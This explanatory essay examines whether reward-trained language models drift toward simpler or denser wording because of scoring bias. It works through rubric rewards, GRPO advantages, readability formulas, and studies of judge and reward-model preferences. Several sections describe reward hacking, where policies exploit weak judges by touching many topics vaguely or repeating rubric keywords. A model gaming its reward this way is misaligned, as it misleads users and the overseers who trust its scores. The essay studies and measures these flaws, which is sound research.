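# Simpler wording in reward-trained language models: scoring bias or real clarity?

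## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what "simpler" can mean

A large language model first learns to predict text, and later training changes how it answers people. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score arithmetic or code by checking the result. It can't do this for open-ended questions about health, law or history, so developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model score each answer against it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports describe such criteria.

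Reward training can change the wording of a model's answers as well as their content. The model may use shorter sentences and more common words, or write longer and denser prose, and the change may have little to do with whether its answers are right. Some of the change may be welcome, since many readers understand plain wording better, but some may come from a flaw in the scoring. Telling these apart requires examining how the score is produced and what people mean by "simpler".

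### From one question to one number

Suppose a person with no medical training asks, "What are the health benefits of exercise?" The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers. In their experiments on medicine and science, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Rubrics as Rewards*) sampled sixteen answers per question. A stronger model had already written a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. The rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, each weighted by category: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 for a "pitfall", which an answer meets by avoiding a particular mistake. Another model, the judge, read each answer and marked every criterion as met (1) or not met (0).

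With w for a criterion's weight and c for its mark, the reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the weights:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division puts every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria counts no more than a question with seven. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that also allows negative weights for undesirable properties. An answer that lacks one of these properties earns the absolute value of that property's weight.

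The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Here are two invented answers to the exercise question.

Answer A: "Regular exercise keeps your heart healthy and makes heart disease less likely. It also helps you sleep."

Answer B: "Habitual physical activity attenuates cardiovascular risk. Current guidance specifies a minimum of 150 minutes per week at moderate intensity."

An equally invented rubric of five criteria, with the category weights of Gunjal and colleagues, gives these marks:

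| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a benefit for mood or sleep | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says how much exercise a person needs each week | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses language that a general reader can follow | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids claiming that exercise can replace prescribed medicine | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
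| Weighted sum | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Each answer lacks one of the two "important" facts, so the answers tie on content. The whole gap of 0.08 comes from the language criterion, which can't contribute more than that because its weight is 0.3 out of 3.6.

Weights cap the effect of wording only when the reward is a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the entire rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, and this version did best overall in their tests. But no weight limits how much an answer's phrasing can change that rating.

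### From the number to a change in the model

Rubric-based training commonly turns rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares an answer only with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

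Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on step size and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the updates moderate.

Suppose the group contains two more answers. Answer C mentions only heart disease, in plain words, and earns 0.61. Answer D meets every criterion and earns 1.00. The group mean is then 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.14. Answer A has an advantage of about +0.15 and answer B of about −0.44, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Without the language criterion, which is worth a twelfth of the rubric, A and B would both score exactly the group mean and have an advantage of zero, so that criterion determines the direction of both updates.

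Criteria on which all the answers score the same cancel out. All four answers avoid the claim about medicine, so that criterion, with its weight of 0.9, contributes nothing to the comparison. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states formally that the advantage changes in proportion to the weighted differences between the sampled answers. A criterion's weight can therefore be a poor guide to its influence during training.

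Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the effect. Suppose the policy has improved until all four answers contain the same facts, but only two meet the criterion about language. The rewards still differ by only 0.08, but the advantages are now +1 and −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the general problem that groups with little spread in their rewards get inflated advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which would shrink the advantages in this example to about +0.04 and −0.04. Under the original formula, a slight preference about wording would gain influence as the answers to a question became more similar in content.

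Two further features of GRPO affect wording. In the simplest version, every token of an answer (a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage. If answer D scored well because of its facts, training still reinforces its phrasing too. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the longer an answer is, the less each token is penalized or reinforced. This favors short good answers and long bad ones, so length can shift even when the judge's scores don't depend on it.

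### Reward hacking

A rubric score stands in for the quality of an answer, which nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. Any informative rubric can therefore be hacked in principle, but whether this happens in a particular training run still has to be checked.

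*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing a policy with a base policy and counting it as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic-control example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Average speed rose, but the true reward fell below what typical human driving achieves.

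Under this definition, evidence of reward hacking must show that the reward rose while the answers served readers worse than the model's answers did before training. A shift to plainer or more technical wording is not evidence of reward hacking by itself.

### Where a preference about wording can enter

Mahmoud and colleagues separate two problems in rubric-based training. The judge may mark criteria as met when stronger judges do not, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. They detect omissions by comparing the verdicts of judges that see the rubric with those of judges that choose the better answer without it. The same distinction helps trace a preference about wording to its source, with one addition for systems that use a reward model instead of a rubric.

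A preference for simpler wording can enter most visibly through the rubric's text. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model that a rubric can cover style and clarity, among other things, and suggested an optional criterion for cases where brevity is valued: "Remains concise and avoids unnecessary detail." They also tested a fixed rubric that applied the same four equally weighted items to every question. One of the four asks for concision, so it controls a quarter of the reward. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) multiplies the whole rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that scores zero for concision therefore loses half its reward, however many criteria it meets.

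A reader of the rubric can see these choices and dispute them. The vocabulary of the criteria is a less obvious influence. One rubric in the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has an optional criterion for mentioning that a certain blood value "indicates severe metabolic acidosis". An answer that tells the patient the blood has become dangerously acidic conveys much the same fact, but a judge that matches phrases may not credit it. Rubrics drawn from expert reference answers probably inherit a good deal of expert vocabulary. Shan and Shao describe a related form of reward hacking in which a policy repeats the rubric's keywords without doing the work they refer to.

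The judge's marks can depend on phrasing even when a criterion concerns only content. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

They then measured how common such errors are. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything needed to satisfy a given criterion and leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the generic statements were deleted instead and the required content was kept, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content thus lowered the rate of credit by only 11 and 25 percentage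 points more than deleting the generic statements. The experiment did not compare plain with technical wording, and loosely written criteria explain part of the result. But it shows that these judges' marks depend on much besides the required content, which leaves ample room for style to affect them.

One such error can reverse an update. Suppose answer B's professional tone leads the judge to credit it with a benefit for sleep that the answer doesn't mention. B's reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92 and the group mean rises to 0.83. B's advantage is now about +0.57, while answer A's drops to about −0.19 even though its marks have not changed. In their analysis of GRPO training, Fan and Yoon also report that correcting one wrong award can flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

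Some training uses a reward model, which learns from many pairs of answers in which people or other models chose the better one, and then gives each answer a single number. The reward model can learn a preference about wording from those choices. For example, if the people comparing answers tended to pick the longer or more neatly formatted one, the reward model will learn that tendency too. Gunjal and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer rubrics, saying that reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. Such a tendency is harder to find than a rubric criterion about concision because it isn't written down. A rubric doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the models used as judges have usually had preference training too, and their scores may reflect biases they learned from it.

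### Short, plain, predictable and clear

"Simpler" can mean at least four things about a text. A text is short if it has few words. It is plain if it uses common words and short sentences, whatever its overall length. It is predictable if a language model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. It is clear to the extent that the intended reader understands it correctly and can use it. Unlike the other three properties, clarity depends on the person reading, so a nurse may understand wording that her patient does not.

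Researchers often mix these properties under the term "readability", which *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) calls overloaded. The measures it surveys include syllable and word counts, as well as perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

The best-known measures of plain wording are two readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from the length of sentences and words. The Flesch Reading Ease score is

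206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

and a higher score means an easier text. When Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) sorted online posts with this formula in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, they counted scores of 80 and above as easy and scores below 30 as very difficult. They call the result a Flesch–Kincaid score, a common confusion of names. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level uses the same two ratios with different constants:

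0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Its result corresponds to a grade in the American school system, so a higher number means a harder text.

The sentence "Exercise makes your heart strong and helps you sleep" has 9 words and 11 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 11/9 − 15.59, or 2.3, and its Reading Ease score is 94.3. The technical sentence "Regular physical activity improves cardiovascular function and reduces insomnia" makes roughly the same claim, also in 9 words, but has 28 syllables. Its grade is 24.6, which is beyond any existing level of schooling, and its Reading Ease score is −65.5. The formulas easily produce such extremes on single sentences and are steadier on whole passages.

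The grade formula began as an estimate of comprehension. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 US Navy personnel a reading test and then passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. There were 18 passages, averaging 170 words. A passage received a given grade if half of the people who read at that grade could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. The researchers then looked for the combination of sentence length and word difficulty that best predicted these grades. Anyone who applies the formula today gets that prediction without testing any readers. Kincaid and colleagues also saw a limit to existing formulas for such manuals. Navy manuals repeat the same technical terms, which probably pushes the computed grade above the difficulty a trained technician experiences.

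Later evidence also suggests treating the formulas as rough guides. Belem and colleagues compared readability measures with human judgments of difficulty in five English datasets and ranked the measures by how well they agreed with those judgments. The Flesch–Kincaid version of Reading Ease had an average rank of 11.8. A count of difficult words did better, at 8.6, and a language model that rated the texts reached 2.4. In explaining their judgments, people mentioned terminology most, but they also cited the topic, the depth of detail and the use of examples, none of which the formulas count. The language model's strong result is of limited help here, because another language model's ratings cannot settle whether language models score wording badly.

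A text can have some of the four properties without the others. "Exercise attenuates cardiovascular morbidity" is only four words long but has a grade of 36.1. A plainer version has 27 words and a grade of 3.7: "When you walk, swim or cycle, your heart has to work hard. Over time it gets stronger, and you are less likely to have a heart attack." The first would earn more from a reward for brevity and less from a reward for plain wording. Most people asking about exercise would get more from the second, though a cardiologist might prefer the first, which makes a slightly different, more general claim.

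Text can be predictable without being short or plainly worded. "Cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death worldwide" contains a long technical word, but a language model can probably predict most of the sentence because health writing repeats it so often. Short, plain words can also be hard to predict. "Exercise makes your heart green and helps you sleep" gets the same grade of 2.3 as the version with "strong", because both words have one syllable, but few models would give "green" a high probability there. This matters because a shift toward familiar phrasing during training could look like a shift toward plain language.

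Replacing "green" with "weak" makes the sentence fluent, plain and false, but its grade is still 2.3. No readability formula can distinguish it from the true sentence, and a reader who relies on the false version ends up worse informed. "No pain, no gain" has all three surface properties. It is short, every word has one syllable, and almost any language model could complete it. The saying is nearly useless as an answer to the question about exercise, and it is bad advice for someone recovering from a heart attack.

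Clarity therefore needs its own measurement, and the obvious way is to ask readers questions about what they have read. Fan and Yoon built an automatic version into their reward. A small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the researchers discarded every question it could get right without that answer. This comes closer to measuring clarity than counting syllables, because credit depends on whether the facts can be recovered from the text. But the reader is a language model, which may process "attenuates cardiovascular risk" easily when a patient would struggle with it. Its correct responses show that the information is in the text, but not whether the person who asked would find it.

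### The question in exact form

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, here the wording. Researchers can score both versions and test how well the intended reader understands each. A preference for one wording is a scoring artefact to the extent that the preferred wording raises the score without helping the intended reader understand correctly.

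If the favoured version earns more reward but the reader understands it no better, the entire difference in reward is an artefact. If the reader does understand it better, the preference is justified, and the artefact is only the part of the extra reward that exceeds the weight the designers meant to give clarity. The definition also applies when the favoured version is the technical one.

Rewriting answer B in plain words, without changing its facts, would raise its reward from 0.72 to 0.81. The increase rewards real help if the person who asked about exercise has never seen the word "attenuates", but it is a scoring artefact if the reader is a cardiologist who understands both versions equally well.

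## What judges and reward models prefer when only the wording changes

Researchers can test a scorer on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer with different wording, before training a policy on its scores. If people also choose between the versions, researchers can see where the scorer's preferences differ from readers'. Some scorers favor technical wording more than people do, some favor long answers, and several recent reward models give a correct answer a lower score for being long.

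### Technical wording against plain wording

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built counterfactual pairs for five features of model-written text, with 100 questions per feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer by adding specialist terms, then rewriting the result in everyday language. In the paper's example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and their majority vote counted as the human choice.

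The paper reports two rates for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the altered version, which for this feature is the one with jargon:

skew = pairs in which the model prefers the altered version / all pairs

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently:

miscalibration = pairs in which model and majority disagree / all pairs

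The ideal miscalibration is zero, but the ideal skew is the rate at which people choose the technical version, not 50%. If people choose it in a fifth of the pairs, a reward model that agrees with them will too.

On average, four reward models chose the technical version in 47.5% of the jargon pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models therefore had little overall preference between the two versions, whereas people clearly preferred the plain one.

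The reward models also disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The models chose the less plain version in 47.5% of pairs and the majority chose it in 20.9%, so if their choices were unrelated, they would disagree in about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The models' scores therefore gave almost no information about which version people would prefer in a given pair. Always choosing the plain version would have produced disagreement in only 20.9% of pairs.

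The same reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of the structure pairs, and people mostly preferred it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges without a rubric. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, so the indifference to jargon may be more typical of reward models than of judges.

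The votes show what readers preferred, which may not match what they understood. The researchers chose voters for fluent English and experience with similar tasks, not for knowledge of the subject. Specialists might have voted differently, since the instruction for the technical versions asked for wording that would suit "a technically proficient audience". Rewriting can also change the content. In the paper's example, the technical version mentions the breakdown of stored fat, while the plain version mentions only body weight. Even so, the voters probably resemble the people who ask a chatbot such questions, and they rarely preferred the jargon. When a reward model scored the technical version higher, the extra reward was therefore probably a scoring artefact in most cases.

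### How a slight tendency in the data becomes a preference

All four reward models had trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one was a list, they had chosen the list 65.5% of the time.

A tendency of 54.4% looks harmless, but reward models can turn a slight majority into a consistent preference. They commonly learn by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

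probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If jargon were the only difference between the answers, a reward model that best fit the 54.4% figure would add ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18, to the reward of every answer with jargon. For lists, the bonus would be about 0.64. The jargon bonus is small, but the model would always score an answer with jargon above an otherwise identical one without it, so its skew would be 100%. Real reward models learn from many features at once, which is one reason the measured skew for jargon was far lower. Small differences can still matter in training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards within a group.

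People chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data but only 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the rewriting made the jargon more noticeable, while in ordinary data jargon appears alongside other features. Answers with technical terms may, for example, have been more accurate or more detailed. If so, the annotators could have been right to choose them, and the reward models would have learned to reward the vocabulary along with the accuracy.

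For each of the five features, the researchers correlated the difference between two answers with the choice between them. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. These averages include sycophancy and length, so they don't measure the effect of jargon alone.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether a tendency in the training data causes a reward model to prefer certain formatting. They first removed every training pair that contained a list, and the resulting model chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A small imbalance in the data can therefore be enough to create a preference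 in the scores. The effect of a few jargon-heavy examples could be smaller, because vocabulary may be harder for a reward model to detect than a bullet point.

Formatting preferences also vary between scorers. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs for each of six features by removing the feature from answers that had it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, with links in 87.3% and with emojis in 86.8%. One reward model, FsfairX, chose bold in 95.5% but emojis in only 15%. Another, ArmoRM, chose bold in 98% and was neutral about lists. In records of earlier comparisons, people also tended to choose answers with bold type and lists, but less strongly than GPT-4, and they did not share its preference for emojis and links. A scorer that favors one surface feature may ignore or penalize another, so a test of formatting or length can't replace a test of vocabulary.

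### Repairing the preference with counter-examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preferences by training the reward models further on examples that contradict them. For jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer used it and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer with specialist terms. They then paired the rewrite with the original winner, which remained the preferred answer. The additional training used 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones.

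Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness, by about 23 percentage points, and fell by 17 points for jargon. It rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. These estimates are rough because each feature was tested on 100 questions. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement on jargon is 3 to 31 points.

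The repaired reward models chose the technical version in about 22% of pairs, almost as rarely as people did (20.9%). Yet their disagreement with people fell only 17 points from just above 50%, so they still disagreed on at least a third of the pairs. Independent choices at those two rates would disagree about as often. The repair therefore seems to have corrected how often the reward models favored jargon without improving their ability to identify the answers where it was warranted.

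This may be because the technical version loses in every pair the researchers added, so the pairs include no example where a specialist term is the better choice. That may do little harm for the public's questions on Chatbot Arena, but for a cardiologist's question, the same training could create a preference for plain wording that doesn't help the reader.

### Complex abstracts and higher scores

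*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) finds a similar gap between models and people in a much larger body of academic writing, though without controlled pairs. The study used 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, following the instructions for the human assessors. Kousha and Thelwall averaged the scores and compared them with the readability of the abstracts.

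Assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers paired each article with the average score of the department that submitted it. For 3,000 articles in the health and life sciences, they also used scores that Thelwall had estimated himself for each article. All comparisons use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when articles that rank higher on one measure tend to rank higher on the other.

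An abstract's Flesch–Kincaid grade correlated positively with ChatGPT's score in 23 of 34 subject areas, counting only statistically significant results. It correlated positively with the assessors' departmental averages in nine areas and negatively in six, including politics and education. Syllables per word, which measures only vocabulary, correlated positively with ChatGPT's score in 28 areas and with the assessors' averages in 11.

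In the smaller Clinical Medicine sample, the correlation between score and sentence length was 0.306 for ChatGPT and 0.150 for Thelwall's estimates. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.329 and 0.124 for the grade itself. One of its tables lists these two numbers under syllables per word, but other figures in the text suggest that two captions were swapped. ChatGPT's correlation is higher under either labeling.

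None of this proves that complex wording raised the scores. Studies with sophisticated methods may need complex abstracts, and their authors may also do better research. The comparison with human assessors partly addresses this, since good research should raise their scores too. But the official assessors could read the articles, while ChatGPT had only titles and abstracts. Any property of an abstract, including the information in it, would probably correlate more strongly with scores based only on the title and abstract. Averaging over departments weakens the assessors' correlations further, although Kousha and Thelwall found a similar gap when they used the individual estimates.

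The comparison with citations avoids the averaging, because each article has its own citation rate. In several biomedical and technical fields, ChatGPT's scores rose with the complexity of the abstract, while citation rates usually fell slightly. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern fits the one in the jargon pairs, where models also gave technical wording more credit than people did. A controlled test would require rewriting the abstracts at different reading levels and having the same model score every version.

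### Reward models that mark down length

Recent reward models don't all favor elaborate answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using one incorrect solution and two correct ones for each problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The "concise" correct solutions were ordinary ones, averaging 171 words. A language model expanded these into verbose versions, averaging 477 words, by adding explanation and context while keeping the same answer.

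The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length had no influence, this percentage would be the same for the concise and verbose versions. The table gives the percentages before and after a correction the researchers devised.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
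| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, scores 83.7% on verbose solutions but does no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length. The 83.7% probably reflects a preference for longer text, since the longer solution in the verbose condition is always the correct one.

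The four newer reward models show the opposite pattern. Skywork-Qwen-8B scores the correct solution higher in 84.9% of cases when it is concise and in 71.0% when it is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the models' developers, who had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

A reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477, so some penalty for padding could be justified, but not one that ranks a correct solution below an incorrect one. Skywork-Qwen-8B makes that error in about 14 more cases per hundred when the correct solution is padded, and those additional errors are a scoring artefact.

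### The linear correction

Before a reward model produces its single number, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The correction rests on the idea that verbosity corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of hidden states. Fein and colleagues estimate this direction, p, by subtracting the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones and scaling the result to length 1. They then remove from any hidden state h the part that lies along p:

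corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The dot in p · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which measures how far h extends in the direction of p.

An invented example shows the effect with two numbers instead of thousands. The first number tracks verbosity and the second tracks correctness, so p = (1, 0). The reward is the second number minus half of the first.

| Solution | Hidden state | Reward before | Corrected state | Reward after |
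|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | (1, 4) | 3.5 | (0, 4) | 4.0 |
| Correct and verbose | (3, 4) | 2.5 | (0, 4) | 4.0 |
| Incorrect and concise | (1, 3.2) | 2.7 | (0, 3.2) | 3.2 |

Before the correction, the verbose correct solution scores lower than the incorrect one. Afterwards, both correct solutions outscore the incorrect one by the same margin. If the reward had instead added half of the first number, the correction would have removed a bonus for length. The procedure therefore works whether a reward model rewards or penalizes long answers, and no one has to decide beforehand which it does.

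The correction was useful but incomplete on real reward models. It raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's result on verbose solutions from 71.0% to 81.4% and AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 56.2% to 75.5%, with little change on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only two points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa dropped to roughly chance on verbose solutions, which is consistent with its having relied only on length. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

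The method takes far less work than retraining, but it removes only what the contrasting examples have in common. The verbose solutions contained extra explanation as well as extra words, so the estimated direction may include both. These experiments have not shown that a similar direction exists for technical vocabulary. Fein and colleagues found that some preferences, including a preference for agreeing with the user, are hard to correct this way.

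### Why the directions differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when length and vocabulary are considered separately. Bharadwaj's team varied vocabulary in the jargon pairs, and Fein's team varied length. A scorer can favor both short text and difficult words. ChatGPT's scores in Clinical Medicine fit this pattern, falling as abstracts got longer (correlation −0.311) but rising with reading grade. Kousha and Thelwall point out that medical journals often impose a fixed structure and a word limit, so the format may partly explain the pattern. In history and philosophy, longer abstracts scored higher.

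The measured effect of length also depends on how researchers vary it. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These figures pool answers to different questions, and a demanding question may need a long answer that also deserves a high reward. Fein and colleagues also had a small language model solve each mathematics problem 64 times and compared solutions to the same problem. The correlation for the newer models was then between −0.03 and 0.03, so ordinary variation in length made almost no difference. The penalty appeared when a solution was padded to nearly three times its original length. Newer reward models can therefore penalize padding heavily enough to misjudge correctness, at least in mathematics, but these results don't show a general preference for short answers.

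Training data are another likely cause of the reversal. The reward models in the jargon experiment, which chose the longer version more often than people did, were trained on an earlier generation of Skywork data than those in the mathematics experiment. The two experiments also used different kinds of questions, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to the change in data.

How much style affects a score depends on the task. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote model answers to 60 questions in informal language and told two judges to ignore style. On essays, Llama 3.3 still scored the informal versions 1.90 points lower out of 10, and Qwen 2.5 scored them 1.20 points lower. In mathematics and programming, the differences were small and not statistically significant. An essay's argument is harder to separate from its phrasing than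 a correct equation, which is recognizable in any style.

However, the informal answers used slang such as "u gotta", not just common words and short sentences. The result shows that these judges penalized informal language, but not whether they would penalize plain, standard English. The test also used only 20 essays, and turning an argument into slang may have weakened it.

Older evidence on essays shows little connection between scores and readability. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 grade more than 3,000 school essays on two topics. The correlation between scores and Flesch–Kincaid grade level ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 for the models and from −0.19 to 0.02 for human graders. On one topic, the correlation between scores and word count was about 0.75 for human graders and 0.20 for GPT-3.5. The human graders may have recognized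 that stronger writers produce more in the time available.

The design of the scoring system may matter as much as the model inside it. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that grades students' short answers about workplace and study situations. GPT-5 models look for specific behaviors in an answer, such as a proposal for resolving a conflict, and a simple statistical model converts these findings into a score. Rewriting 545 answers at higher and lower Flesch–Kincaid grades while preserving their meaning generally had little effect on the scores. Restating the scenario at the end of an answer made it 77% longer on average but had practically no effect on its score. Repeating the whole answer lowered the score slightly.

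This system is more like a rubric than the reward models are, because it checks for defined content instead of scoring the answer as a whole. Its developers deliberately left writing quality out of what it measures and fitted the final score to trained human graders' ratings. A rubric that a language model writes from an expert's reference answer has neither safeguard.

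## Why training on checklists often makes answers longer and denser

Reward training was already making answers longer before rubrics became common. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models against reward models in three experiments. Average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens when the reward model was based on people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), from 203 to 257 when it was based on upvotes on technical forum answers (Stack), and from 59 to 94 when it was based on machine-generated choices between chat replies (RLCD).

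Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band should come from something other than length. These gains made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is rough because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same band. A more restrained training run had more overlap and gave 15%.

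They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Language models acting as annotators preferred answers from the model trained for length over the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. These annotators may be biased toward long answers. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were even longer. Training for length therefore seems to have changed the content too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

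Rubric training has often lengthened answers as well, although specific criteria should reduce this problem. Recent experiments suggest three causes: errors by the judge, criteria that mostly reward added content, and the way the reward adds up the criteria.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

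Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three panel judges reject criteria that account for 8 of that 20, the rate is 40%. A criterion is left out of the 8 if even one panel judge accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

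With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge.

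A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29%, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required claim. All these errors let an answer earn credit by touching on many subjects without stating anything precisely.

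However, judge errors can't fully explain the longer answers. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge, but also 2.8 times as long under the strong one.

### Winning with the rubric and losing without it

The medical run with the strong judge is more revealing because few of its rewards were mistaken. When the panel of three models judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the same model before rubric training on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

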